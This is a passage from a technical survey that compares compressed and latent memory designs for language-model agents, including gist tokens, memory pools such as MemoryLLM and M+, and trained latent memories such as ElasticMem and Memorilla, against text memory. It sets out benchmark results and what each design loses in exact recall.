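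When the models were given the sequence to look for before the text, those with fixed-size memory handled much longer inputs than they had trained on, because they could ignore everything that didn't match. An agent doesn't have this advantage when it saves a session without knowing what it will later be asked.

### Where gist tokens fail

Gist tokens lie between these cases. Their number grows with the text, but more slowly than an ordinary cache. A year before UniGist, much of the same team studied what this costs. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to compress texts of up to 16,000 tokens, one 2,048-token segment at a time. Their best design spread the gist tokens evenly through each segment and kept their keys and values. These are its scores:

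| Task | Full attention | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with retrieved passages | 61.8 | 60.6 | 57.6 | 55.4 | 53.1 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 37.6 |
| Summarization | 23.8 | 21.0 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 16.1 |
| Classification from many examples | 62.3 | 70.6 | 68.1 | 49.3 | 36.4 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 39.9 | 23.4 | 14.5 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
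| Synthetic recall | 93.9 | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 11.9 |

At a ratio of 4, compression did little harm on questions about the general topic of the text. Deng and colleagues list summarization among the tasks that barely suffer, although its score dropped by 30% at a ratio of 8. Scores on synthetic recall tasks, such as returning one value from a long list of key-value pairs, fell by more than half even at the lowest ratio. With Qwen2-7B, the score fell from 81.8 to 15.5.

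Compression improved classification, where the model labels a sentence after seeing many labeled examples. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because a full-attention model trained further on the same data scored only 60.0. The pattern shared by the examples probably matters more than their exact wording, and compression may make that pattern clearer. The effect depends on the model, though, since Qwen2-7B hardly gained.

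Deng and colleagues measured how much of the text survived compression by training a separate 8-billion-parameter model to reconstruct the original tokens from each gist token. The model got 77.3% of the tokens right at a compression ratio of 4, 39.9% at 8 and 10.0% at 32. They then identified three patterns in the failures.

The model predicted text worst just after a segment boundary, where it had to rely almost entirely on gist tokens. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy was about 32% when an answer began exactly at a boundary, compared with over 50% in the main test.

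Compression can make text that doesn't fit its surroundings harder to recall, whereas under full attention such text tends to make a needle test easier. Deng and colleagues took collections of documents that were mostly about one person and inserted a sentence giving either that person's "special number" or the special number of an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At a compression ratio of 4, the model returned each number in about 84% of cases. At a ratio of 8, it returned the person's number in 69.2% of cases and Mr. Tree's in 59.0%. When the sentence named a favorite food instead, the rates were 50.7% and 35.8%.

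The model also had to return 32-digit identifiers. With full attention, a model that got the first four digits right almost always got the rest. With gist tokens, the share of answers with all 32 digits correct was less than half the share with the first four correct. A 2.4% chance of error on each further digit would be enough to make half of the correct beginnings end in a wrong identifier. Deng and colleagues point out that compression spreads a long string across several gist tokens. It also removes the individual digits that a transformer would match against when it copies, which may be why the model loses track of its position in the string.

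Two changes to training together raised synthetic recall from 40.6 to 62.1 at a compression ratio of 4, but only from 13.8 to 14.9 at a ratio of 16. One made a small decoder reconstruct the text behind each gist token, and the other gave more weight to words that the model could predict only from earlier segments. On texts of 32,000 tokens, twice the length used in training, recall at a ratio of 4 fell to 34.9 even with both changes, while full attention still scored 88.7. This drop matters more for agent memory than for single documents because an agent's history keeps growing.

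### How much UniGist repaired

Training in chunks let models neglect their gist tokens, and Deng and colleagues found this neglect even on tasks that needed a fact from an earlier chunk. Part of the problem was therefore how models read the memory, and storing more detail would not have fixed that part. UniGist dropped training in chunks.

The new training removed the loss at segment boundaries, and predictions became about equally good at every position. UniGist scored 91.3 on synthetic recall with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 61.8 for the chunk-trained Activation Beacon and between 18.6 and 31.6 for four methods that delete tokens from the cache. One recall test asks for a single long identifier among many, and UniGist was the only compression method that came close to full attention on it.

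UniGist still scored below full attention on ranking passages (45.5 against 55.1) and summarization (22.9 against 28.9). It scored higher on questions about long documents (45.5 against 43.5) and on classification from many examples (85.8 against 81.8). All of these scores are for a compression ratio of 4, where the older gist tokens also showed no particular weakness for unexpected content. They don't establish how well the new training would preserve unexpected details at a ratio of 8 or 16.

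### Questions that need several facts

When an answer depends on two stored facts, an agent can fail because one is missing from memory or because the model doesn't connect them. Testing each fact separately as well can distinguish these cases. If the model answers both single questions correctly but gets the combined one wrong, the memory has kept the facts and the model has failed to combine them.

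*LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which compression lost a number the model needed. The case comes from LightThinker, the earlier of the paper's two systems, which compresses a model's own reasoning as it works. After each paragraph, the model condenses what it has just written into seven or nine gist tokens and discards the words. In one GSM8K problem, it reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then wrote a wrong solution. It needed the numbers 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000, but the second compression had kept only the last two. Zhu and colleagues say that such failures are common on GSM8K.

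Average scores barely show what compressed tokens lose in exact recall and multi-step reasoning. LightThinker cut the peak number of tokens in context by 70%, while a Qwen model's average accuracy over four benchmarks went from 62.9% to 62.8%. A Llama model's accuracy fell more, from 71.3% to 66.9%.

LightThinker++, the later system, replaces the gist tokens with plain text. The model writes a short summary of each finished step, and the program hides the full version but keeps it, so the model can reopen it later. Zhu and colleagues compared the approaches on the same training data:

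| How the model keeps its earlier reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| In full | 60.1 | 59.7 |
| As gist tokens | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| As text summaries that it can't reopen | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| As text summaries that it can reopen | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The summaries did better than gist tokens even when the model couldn't go back to the original text. But the comparison somewhat favors summaries, because the training data came from a larger model that also worked with summaries. That model's reasoning steps were dense, with little repetition. Zhu and colleagues suspect that gist tokens work well for rambling text, where the model can reconstruct a lost detail from its surroundings, but that losing one sign or constant from a dense step breaks the rest of the calculation. LightThinker also compresses at every paragraph break, while LightThinker++ lets the model decide when to compress.

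Being able to reopen the original step accounts for about four to six points. The models did this more on harder problems. Reopening a step and closing it again made up 5.8% of memory operations on MMLU and 21.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In one example, a model worked out that a boy owned two Lego sets, lost this fact when it summarized the step, and reopened the step to get it back.

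Compression with reopening also did better than keeping all the text. The largest gain for Qwen was on GPQA, from 32.5% to 38.2%. Zhu and colleagues credit a cleaner context, but all methods had the same context limit, so some of the gain may have come from compression leaving more room for reasoning. Either way, the result supports short text whose source can be reopened, and doesn't extend to vectors that have replaced their source.

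The evidence on connecting facts is less direct. In the 2024 study of gist tokens, scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 64.8% to 59.2% at a compression ratio of 4 and to 55.0% at 32. Deng and colleagues attribute this to answers several hundred tokens long, which cross segment boundaries and force the model to continue from a compressed version of its own reasoning. GSM8K scores stayed within one point of full attention even at a ratio of 32, but the text added to fill the context was extra worked examples that the model hardly needed, so this result is weak evidence about reasoning from compressed facts.

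The score for retrieved passages in the first table is an average over four datasets, including HotpotQA, which requires multi-step reasoning. That average fell by only 1.2 points at a ratio of 4, but the HotpotQA score could have fallen further. xRAG lost much of the benefit of the full passages on HotpotQA, but we can't tell from a wrong final answer whether the fact was missing or the model couldn't use it.

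Petrov and colleagues found that gisting delays information by one layer, which plausibly explains why a model might have both facts it needs and still fail. Suppose a question asks where the maker of a tool works. The model has to identify the maker before it can look up the employer, and if information arrives late, fewer layers remain for the second lookup. If this explanation is right, writing down each fact before combining them should help, since the model could then work from ordinary text.

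### The key, the preference and the change of database

In the example session, the access key is the hardest item for gist tokens to preserve because it is random, unrelated to the topic, and long enough to span several gist tokens. With the gist tokens of 2024, the model would probably start the key correctly and then produce wrong characters. UniGist should do better, but its recall scores are too low for a string that has to be right every time. A checksum saved as text would at least let a program reject a wrong key.

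The preference for one-line commit messages is a single remark in a session about databases, much like the sentence about Mr. Tree. It would probably survive at a compression ratio of 4, but with a greater risk of being lost at 8 or above. If the session also contains several commits with one-line messages, the classification results suggest that this pattern is more likely to be preserved than the remark.

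SQLite and PostgreSQL are central to the session, so both names should survive moderate compression. Gist tokens stay in the order of the text, so the sequence of events remains available. Any figures from the load test could disappear, as the 8,000 did in the math problem.

Jelassi and colleagues cite work in which recurrent networks, which have a fixed-size state, tracked a small changing value over long inputs more reliably than transformers did. Such a memory might well return "PostgreSQL" tomorrow but have lost the reason for leaving SQLite.

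## Language models with a built-in pool of memory vectors

A memory pool is a set of vectors built into the model. The model attends to the pool whenever it processes a token and rewrites part of it whenever new text arrives. A fixed-size pool holds what remains of everything the model has read, unlike a saved KV cache, which holds one text and does not change.

Some papers count the numbers in a pool as parameters, but the model uses them differently from ordinary weights. It looks up pool vectors through attention and writes new ones during a forward pass, with no training step.

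### MemoryLLM: replacing vectors at random

*MEMORYLLM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a pool of 7,680 vectors to each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, for a total of about a billion numbers, or 2 GB at 16 bits each.

The model writes text into the pool in chunks of up to 512 tokens. Each layer processes the chunk together with the 256 newest vectors in its pool, and its last 256 outputs become new memory vectors. The program then deletes 256 of the layer's old vectors at random and appends the new ones. If the pool holds $N$ vectors and each write replaces $K$ of them, an old vector survives $t$ later writes with probability

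$$\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^t$$

Here $N/K = 30$, so a vector's chance of surviving 20 writes is $(29/30)^{20} \approx 0.51$, and about half of a chunk's 256 vectors remain in each layer. After 164 writes, or about 84,000 tokens, the expected number remaining in each layer falls below one.

The 30,000-token example session would take 59 writes. At the end, the pool would retain about 18% of the vectors from the chunk with the access key, 37% from the chunk with the decision to use SQLite and 76% from the chunk with the switch to PostgreSQL. More of the PostgreSQL decision would survive only because it is newer. Deletion is random, so the access key's vectors disappear as fast as those from idle remarks made at the same time.

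Wang and colleagues also tried blending old and new vectors instead of deleting some. Blending damaged both, and the model couldn't fully recover even the text it had just read. Writing fewer vectors per chunk slows forgetting, but the model recalls each chunk less well to begin with. With 256 vectors, the model answered 46% of NaturalQA questions and 39% of SQuAD questions correctly right after reading the relevant passage. With 128, it answered 34% and 25% correctly.

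After 20 writes, the model still did better than with no passage, but worse than the survival formula would predict. Wang and colleagues suggest that a partly deleted passage may no longer yield an exact answer. They also ran 650,000 consecutive writes and found no decline in the model's ability to answer questions about the latest passage. This test shows that the pool doesn't break down with use, but it doesn't measure how long a fact lasts.

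The pool did well at absorbing single new facts. The CounterFactual benchmark gives a model a false statement and checks whether it adopts the statement, recognizes it in other words and leaves its other knowledge alone:

| Llama-2-7B, % correct | New fact | New fact, reworded | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.7 | 16.6 | 83.4 |
| ROME, which edits the weights | 82.6 | 75.2 | 55.8 |
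| IKE, which puts the fact in the prompt | 99.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 |
| MemoryLLM | 98.5 | 82.2 | 57.0 |

MemoryLLM had the best combined score, although plain text in the prompt conveyed the fact better. All three methods considerably disturbed answers to unrelated questions.

On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, MemoryLLM beat other models of its time on four of six datasets. It averaged 24.1 when it read up to 16,000 tokens through the pool, but it did nearly as well, averaging 23.5, when an ordinary keyword search picked out 4,000 tokens for it.

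### M+: keeping what the pool drops

*M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to Llama-3.1-8B and keeps the vectors that the earlier version discarded. Each layer has a pool of 10,240 vectors, and vectors randomly deleted from it move to a long-term store outside the GPU. The store holds up to 150,000 vectors per layer and drops the oldest when full. When new input arrives, each layer retrieves 2,560 vectors from the store and puts them in chronological order.

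A trained retriever chooses which vectors to fetch. One small network turns the input's hidden states into short query vectors, another turns each stored vector into a short key, and the retriever fetches the vectors whose keys have the highest dot products with the queries. During training, the program splits a document into chunks and writes all but the last into the pool. The retriever learns to give high scores to vectors from the same document as the last chunk and low scores to vectors that were already in the pool.

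Wang and colleagues tested retention with 100 questions from each of two datasets, placing unrelated passages between the fact and the question. They report that M+ extended retention from under 20,000 tokens to over 160,000. A version without the long-term store already reached about 50,000 tokens on SQuAD, so some of the gain came from the newer base model, a larger pool and longer training documents. At 160,000 tokens, the retriever recovered roughly 30% of the vectors that held the answer, compared with 3% for random selection.

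M+ did worse than plain Llama-3.1-8B on shorter documents, averaging 32.8 on LongBench with 16,000 tokens, compared with 35.8. Most of the loss came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the random deletion and to the way M+ writes text into memory, since each chunk can attend only to a few recent memory vectors rather than all the earlier text.

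In a test on whole books, M+ outscored both the same 8-billion-weight model limited to 16,000 tokens and a 3-billion-weight model that could read 128,000. The obvious comparison is with the 8-billion-weight model using its full window of 128,000 tokens, but Wang and colleagues compared M+ with it only on speed.

M+ saves GPU memory but not storage. It writes one vector of 4,096 numbers per layer for every two tokens of text. Llama-3.1-8B's ordinary key-value cache takes exactly the same space to store two tokens without loss.

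### MemDefrag: why retention falls so fast

Yan, Mao and Guo (2026), in *MemDefrag*, tested both systems again on 500 questions per dataset and got much worse results. These are the percentages of correct answers after 10 and 50 writes:

| Llama-3.1-8B with | NaturalQA, 10 | NaturalQA, 50 | SQuAD, 10 | SQuAD, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| MemoryLLM | 23.4 | 17.4 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
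| M+ | 26.2 | 17.6 | 44.0 | 20.2 |
| MemDefrag, best fragment | 66.0 | 43.0 | 76.6 | 21.6 |
| MemDefrag, best two fragments | 66.8 | 37.8 | 78.2 | 27.2 |

After fifty writes, or about 25,600 tokens, M+ had fallen almost to the no-memory level on NaturalQA. This is hard to reconcile with retention beyond 160,000 tokens. If Yan and colleagues shuffled the stored fragments after every write in this test, as they did elsewhere, that may have hurt M+, because it learned to read its vectors in order of age. Until someone else repeats the tests, the 160,000-token figure is best treated as a favorable case.

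Accuracy can also fall when nothing is deleted. Yan and colleagues built a simple pool that kept every hidden state of every passage uncompressed, yet accuracy on NaturalQA fell from 73.2% to 9.4% within 20 writes, below the score with no memory. They attribute this mainly to the model reading each passage's vectors at a different position from the one it computed them for. Accuracy fell less when the same passages were in the prompt as ordinary text.

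However, the model could often still locate the right passage. With 20 passages in the pool, attention in layer 13 of 32 was highest for the correct one in 85.6% of cases. MemDefrag ranks the passages by the attention they get in that layer, keeps the top one to four for the current question and places the highest-ranked one nearest to the question. When the pool is full, it removes the most predictable tokens from every passage. The method requires no training and also works on larger models. With Mistral-Small-24B, accuracy after 50 writes was 49.2%, compared with 4.0% for the simple pool.

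MemDefrag's pool doesn't compress the text, so its 12,800 slots fill up after about 26 writes, and accuracy then drops quickly. On SQuAD, its lead over M+ had nearly vanished by the 50th write. Adding only the reordering to M+ raised its NaturalQA score from 17.6% to 19.2%, so most of the lead probably comes from keeping passages whole and leaving out irrelevant ones. A text memory with a search function does both. In Yan and colleagues' control, which used plain-text passages, layer 13 ranked the correct passage first every time.

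### Sparse keys, gates and a matrix that can forget

Other designs differ mainly in what they store and how they overwrite it. *Memory³* (2024) converts a large reference collection into keys and values that the model can fetch, so it stores general knowledge rather than a record of conversations. The collection had about 110 million passages, and their full keys and values would have filled 7.17 petabytes. To reduce this, Memory³ uses only the first half of the layers, shares key-value heads to cut their number from 40 to 8, and keeps 8 of every 128 tokens for each head. These cuts reduce the size by a factor of 160, to about 46 terabytes, before a further compression step. The compressed memory is still far too large for a laptop, so the paper suggests keeping it on a server.

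LM2 places a gated memory bank beside the attention layers. The gate $g$ sets how much of a stored vector $m$ gives way to a new candidate $\tilde m$:

$$m' = (1-g)\odot m + g\odot \tilde m$$

When $g$ is near 0, the old content stays intact, so the model can learn to protect a fact that MemoryLLM would delete by chance. *G-MemLLM* (2026) attaches a memory bank with this kind of gate to a frozen model.

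Das, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Larimar*, built a memory for correcting and removing facts. An encoder turns each short statement into one vector, and the memory is a matrix $M$ of 512 rows with 768 numbers each. Every statement is spread over many rows. A write or a deletion updates the matrix in one step:

$$C_i = C_{i-1} + \alpha_i W_i^{\top}W_i, \qquad M_i = M_{i-1} + \alpha_i\, C_i^{-1} W_i^{\top}(Z_i - W_i M_{i-1})$$

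$Z_i$ holds the encoded statements, $W_i$ sets how much each row contributes to them, and $C_i$ tracks the rows used so far. As in ARMT, the update depends on the difference between the new content and what the matrix already returns. Setting $\alpha_i = 1$ writes a statement and $\alpha_i = -1$ removes it. Removal leaves the matrix that best fits all the remaining statements, but it requires the encoding of the old statement, which means knowing exactly what to remove.

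With GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, Larimar adopted 99.6% of new facts and took 1.7 seconds, compared with 13.9 seconds for ROME. When the question was worded differently, Larimar scored 88.4% and ROME scored 99.1%. Larimar's recall was close to 100% for up to 512 facts, the number of rows in its memory, and fell to 82% for 1,024.

Das and colleagues also stored 512 facts in the memory, then removed one and wrote "unknown" in its place. The model never returned the removed fact and still recalled 99.3% of the others. With 1,024 facts stored, it recalled 71% of the others. On a second dataset, it recalled 86% with 512 facts stored and 50% with 1,024. Selective forgetting therefore works when the memory is not too full, at least for single-sentence facts.

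### Why the pools have stayed in research models

Training is the most obvious obstacle. MemoryLLM needed three days on eight A100 GPUs. M+, which has only 8 billion weights, needed about five weeks on eight A100s before training with the long-term store began. An operator who moves to a new base model has to train again. Yan and colleagues say that the cost of training has kept the released versions small.

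The contents of different sources also mix. MemoryLLM and M+ process each chunk with the newest memory vectors in view, so what the model writes about one project may carry traces of the project before it. During reading, the vectors from all sources compete for attention. A service would need a separate pool for each user, at 2 GB apiece for MemoryLLM, and a user with several projects might need several. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) names stable updates and addressing as the general difficulties of memories that a model can write to. (Deletion from mixed stores comes up in a later section.)

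Newer designs try to keep vectors from different sources apart. *Tell Me What To Learn* (2026) builds on MemoryLLM and uses a written instruction to guide what the model learns from a document. Its long-term store groups vectors by document, and the model retrieves whole groups for the most relevant documents. An agent could group vectors by project in the same way, so that answers about one project don't draw on another's vectors.

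*MemOnce* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets the memory grow. It keeps the last layer's hidden states for only the final eighth of the tokens in each segment of text. For a new input, it selects the relevant vectors once, and small trained networks turn them into keys and values for every attention layer. Nie and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-4B with MemOnce scored on average 5.77% higher than the same model with the full text in context, across five memory benchmarks of 4,000 to 1 million tokens. They also report an 18.68% lead over M+.

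These are the developers' own figures, and part of the gain over the full text may come from the extra training. They also report a cache 1,313 times smaller at 1 million tokens, but that figure includes only the vectors active on the GPU. The complete bank, stored in ordinary memory or on disk, keeps growing with the text.

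## Latent memory built for agents, compared with text memory

Since late 2025, researchers have built latent memories specifically for agents and usually reported large gains over text memory systems. Researchers can attribute a gain to the form of the memory only if both systems have the same base model, history and training. A latent memory always needs training because ordinary models aren't trained on soft tokens, while a text memory can work without it. But training on a benchmark's own examples also teaches a model what kind of answer scores well, which would help a text memory too. The text system also has to be strong, with search over the original records as well as summaries.

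Text memory also loses content when a program summarizes records or extracts facts from them. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests whether chat assistants can find a stated fact, combine information from several sessions, reason about time, keep up with changed facts and decline to answer when the history contains no answer. Commercial assistants and long-context models showed "substantial performance drops". ChatGPT with its memory feature scored far below GPT-4o reading the whole history. Splitting sessions into smaller records, adding extracted facts to the search keys and taking dates into account all improved the results, so how well a text baseline performs depends heavily on how it is built.

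*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a weak text baseline. It tested Mem0, a text memory in which a model extracts facts from each record, on 100 biomedical questions from PubMedQA. Qwen3-8B answered 67% correctly with the full source text, 24% with Mem0's facts and 21% with no text at all. Mem0 had reduced the source text from an average of 324 tokens to 8. Mem0 is meant for conversations and is poorly suited to research abstracts, so outperforming it on them is only weak evidence for a latent memory.

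### Experience in an adapter or in a text archive

Zhang, Fu and Yan (2025), in *MemGen*, give a frozen model new memories while it is writing its answer. At commas, periods and similar breaks, an adapter called the trigger examines the hidden states so far, $H$, and computes the probability $p$ that the model needs a memory. If the trigger fires, a second adapter, the weaver, generates $K$ soft tokens, and the model continues with these in view:

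$$p = \sigma(\text{Trigger}(H)), \qquad M = \text{Weaver}(H) \in \mathbb{R}^{K \times d}$$

MemGen's soft tokens serve only the current task. Its lasting memory is mainly in the weaver's weights, although the weaver can also use retrieved text. The frozen model keeps its general abilities, but adding a new session to the weaver's weights takes more training.

MemGen beat ExpeL and AWM, two systems that store experience outside the model, by up to 38.22%. It beat GRPO (group relative policy optimization) by up to 13.44%. GRPO trains the model itself by sampling several attempts at a task and reinforcing those with rewards above the group's average. MemGen's maximum lead was much smaller over GRPO, which also trained on the tasks, though the two maximums may come from different tasks.

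*LatentMem* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) stores complete records of earlier runs by teams of agents as text. For a new task, it finds the most similar record, and a trained network called the composer turns that record into eight soft tokens for each agent. The composer also reads a description of the agent's role, so a programmer and a reviewer get different memories from the same record. The agents' models stay frozen, and a variant of GRPO trains the composer on whether the team succeeds.

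This design keeps much of the convenience of text because people can read and delete the records, and an operator who changes models can train a new composer on the old archive. Fu and colleagues report gains of up to 19.36% over the same teams without it, with half the token use of mainstream memory designs. The gain was 7.10% on planning problems unlike those the composer was trained on.

### The same passages as vectors and as text

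*NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on facts, where small details matter. Its encoder reads a passage and takes the hidden state at the last position as the first memory vector. It then feeds each vector back in as the next input to produce another, until it has 15. In training, the model first learns to repeat a passage. Later training steps replace the first block of the passage with one vector, then the first two blocks with two vectors, and so on, adjusting the encoder so that a frozen decoder can restore the missing text. Without this gradual schedule, the F1 score of the restored text on RACE fell from 0.855 to 0.739.

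The evaluation gave every method passages that contained the evidence, so differences in search couldn't affect the result. Another model judged the answers, and the table shows the percentage correct:

| Input to the model | HotpotQA | SQuAD | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 93.5 | 93.4 | 69.9 | 69.7 |
| NextMem vectors, first decoded into text | 80.7 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 54.0 |
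| NextMem vectors | 51.8 | 32.2 | 28.7 | 19.7 |
| In-context autoencoder slots | 85.7 | 77.8 | 54.1 | 49.7 |

The original text gave the best results in every test. NextMem's vectors were much more useful after the model had decoded them into text, but decoding loses the saving in prompt length. The autoencoder did better when the model read its slots directly, but it used 128 slots for passages of about 128 tokens, so it didn't shorten the prompt either. Zhang and colleagues describe a trade-off between restoring a text accurately and producing vectors that a model can follow.

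NextMem's vectors can also serve as a search index, though a dedicated search model did better. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, the search model placed a relevant passage in the top five for 80.1% of questions, and NextMem did so for 43.8%. Even when rounded to 4 bits, the vectors for one passage take up about 35 KB, roughly 60 times the size of its text.

### Training text memory too

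Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ElasticMem*, come closest to giving text and latent memory the same training. Their system divides the history into chunks. A frozen model reads each chunk once and saves its last 20 hidden states, with the final state also serving as a search key. When a question arrives, the working model generates one token, and the hidden state after that token becomes the search query. A small network then assigns each retrieved chunk $j$ a budget $b_j$, and the program passes on that many of the chunk's saved states $C_j$, counting from the end:

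$$Z_j = P\big(C_j[-b_j:]\big), \qquad b_j \in \{0, 1, \dots, 20\}$$

The trained projector $P$ turns the states into soft tokens. A chunk that resembles the question but doesn't help can get a budget of zero. GRPO trains the budget network, the projector and an adapter on the model, using task success as the reward. A fact near the start of a long chunk can reach the saved states only through attention, and the frozen model was never trained to gather facts in those states.

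With Qwen2.5-7B, ElasticMem averaged 83% on four sets of questions about long histories, MemGen averaged 67%, and the best of seven text systems averaged 43%. But Feng and colleagues trained every latent method on each task, while the text systems followed their standard procedures, so for two of the tasks they also trained a text memory on the same examples. In ALFWorld, an agent does household jobs, such as heating an apple, in a simulated home described in text.

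| Qwen2.5-7B with | LoCoMo, % correct | ALFWorld, % completed |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained text system | 42 | 42 |
| Text memory, trained on example answers | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| Text memory, trained with GRPO | 65.0 | 42.0 |
| Text memory, GRPO and a larger adapter | 68.2 | 44.9 |
| ElasticMem without the trained projector | 73.9 | 46.0 |
| ElasticMem | 84.1 | 52.9 |

On LoCoMo, the trained text memory closed about three-fifths of the gap between the best untrained text system and ElasticMem. ElasticMem still led by 16 points there and by 8 on ALFWorld, which is the best evidence here for a real advantage of latent memory. That advantage is uncertain because the number of trainable weights wasn't exactly matched and Feng and colleagues report no error margins. The prompts also listed the possible answers, so the model only had to recognize the right one, and the test can't show whether it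 could reproduce something like a 32-character access key.

Some of what ElasticMem learned carried over to other tasks. After training only on ALFWorld, it answered 62.1% of LoCoMo questions correctly, far more than the untrained text systems. Feng and colleagues compared it only with MemGen in this setting, so we don't know how well a trained text memory would transfer. MemGen completed 36% of the ALFWorld jobs, compared with 42% for Mem0, an untrained text system.

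Token savings also depend on the task. ElasticMem used an average of 443 tokens per question, including the question and answer, compared with 1,157 for the text system that used the fewest. In ALFWorld, where the agent's observations and actions take up much of the prompt, ElasticMem used 9,033 tokens per episode, compared with 9,933 for the text system that used the fewest.

### Memorilla: sixteen tokens from a whole collection

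Fallahpour and colleagues built Memorilla, which uses a frozen embedding model (the kind used for search) to turn each document into a single vector of 2,560 numbers. For each question, Memorilla reads all the vectors instead of selecting documents, and produces 16 soft tokens, which go before the question in the prompt of a frozen Qwen3-8B.

It starts with 16 learned vectors, or slots, $Q_0$. The slots first attend to the question's embedding $z_q$, then to the matrix $Z$ of all document vectors, and a projection $W$ converts the result into the language model's input format:

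$$Q = Q_0 + \text{Attn}(Q_0;\, z_q), \qquad R = Q + \text{Attn}(Q;\, Z), \qquad M = R\,W \in \mathbb{R}^{16 \times 4096}$$

$\text{Attn}(A; B)$ means that the rows of $A$ attend to $B$. The equations leave out normalization and small feed-forward networks. Memorilla attends to the documents twice. Attending to the question first matters. On PersonaMem-v2, which tests whether a model can adapt to preferences a user has only hinted at, a smaller version of Memorilla scored 44.0%, compared with 34.7% for a comparable design that never saw the question. Training with 128 slots instead of 16 didn't help.

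The documents have no positions in these equations, so their order can't affect the result. If one document records the choice of SQLite and another the switch to PostgreSQL, Memorilla can determine which came later only from dates or other clues in the documents.

Training has three stages and adjusts about 194 million weights, all in the memory module. The module first learns to help Qwen3-8B paraphrase 1.98 million Wikipedia passages. It then trains on 1.34 million examples of question answering and summarization, and finally on the training splits of all eight evaluation benchmarks. Fallahpour and colleagues trained it further on PersonaMem-v2 and on PersonalizationV4, a benchmark they generated with GPT-5 models.

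The text methods used the same Qwen3-8B without training. MemoRAG has another model read the whole collection and write clues for a search. LLMLingua-2 deletes less important words. The table also includes xRAG, which represents one retrieved document as one soft token, because Fallahpour and colleagues trained it on each benchmark too.

| Benchmark and measure | No memory | All documents as text | Best other text method | xRAG, trained | Memorilla |
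|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactKG, % correct | 65.97 | 80.43 | 80.38 (MemoRAG) | 78.98 | 84.33 |
| PersonaMem-v2, % correct | 25.64 | 27.92 | 28.76 (MemoRAG) | 30.90 | 44.60 |
| PersonalizationV4, % correct | 58.30 | 59.12 | 67.88 (MemoRAG) | 62.64 | 66.65 |
| PubMedQA, % correct | 21.00 | 67.00 | 69.00 (LLMLingua-2) | 36.00 | 59.00 |
| TriviaQA, % exact match | 36.00 | 52.60 | 56.60 (MemoRAG) | 47.00 | 57.00 |
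| NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L | 10.71 | 17.99 | 20.51 (MemoRAG) | 16.92 | 19.31 |
| LaMP-4 headlines, ROUGE-L | 12.24 | 14.21 | 15.09 (search) | 16.10 | 18.15 |
| LaMP-7 tweets, ROUGE-L | 43.13 | 43.71 | 44.11 (search) | 46.84 | 48.37 |

ROUGE-L measures overlap with a reference text. Memorilla leads on five benchmarks and on average uses far fewer document tokens than any of the text methods. On FactKG, which asks whether a claim agrees with a collection of facts, the full text takes 108 times as many tokens as Memorilla. Each FactKG document is a single fact of about 13 tokens, so one vector has little to encode. On PubMedQA, the whole source fits easily into the prompt, so compression has little benefit. Memorilla falls 10 points behind the best text method there, a difference of 10 answers on a test of only 100 questions.

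Memorilla's performance also depends on the kind of question. Fallahpour and colleagues compared it on NarrativeQA with a search that put the 50 closest passages into the prompt. Memorilla scored 4.91 points higher on "why" questions and 7.02 higher on "how" questions, but 3.45 lower on "who" and 2.93 lower on "which". They suggest that the vectors preserve the general course of a story and lose exact names, but note that the questions also differ in answer length. In the coding session, Memorilla might therefore help explain why the project changed databases, but would probably be a poor place to store an access key.

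The two methods often fail on different questions. On FactKG, Memorilla was right and the search wrong on 15.9% of the claims, and the reverse was true for 10.0%, so combining them could help. An agent could do this with little extra computation, since both use the same document vectors.

Memorilla's reported speed advantage is over reading every document as text, not over such a search. With 512 documents of 250 tokens each, Memorilla took 0.74 seconds to answer, compared with 19.9 seconds when Qwen3-8B read them all as text. With only one document as text, Qwen3-8B took 0.75 seconds, so an agent that fetches a few short passages would be about as fast as Memorilla. Saving the KV cache of the full text would also avoid much of the 19.9 seconds.

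### What the training contributed

On PersonaMem-v2 and both LaMP benchmarks, xRAG used a single vector from a single document and beat every text method. Much of its lead probably comes from training on the benchmark's examples, since Qwen3-8B had far more information when it read the whole collection as text. The LaMP tasks ask for a headline or tweet in a particular person's style, and training on thousands of them also teaches a model what these headlines and tweets generally look like.

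Fallahpour and colleagues ran two checks that help separate the effect of training from that of memory. In one, they trained a LoRA adapter on the same examples but gave it no documents. Memorilla beat the adapter on all eight benchmarks, though the differences on PubMedQA and LaMP-7 were within noise. The adapter used a model half the size of Memorilla's, so the comparison, if anything, favored Memorilla.

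The researchers also replaced the stored vectors with random noise in smaller versions of the system. On FactKG, this lowered Memorilla's score by 5.93 points, from 82.56% to about 76.6%. The design that was not given the question scored 78.72%, and the noise did not lower its score, so it had reached that score without using the documents. The larger Qwen3-8B, which was not trained on FactKG, scored 80.43% when given all the documents as text.

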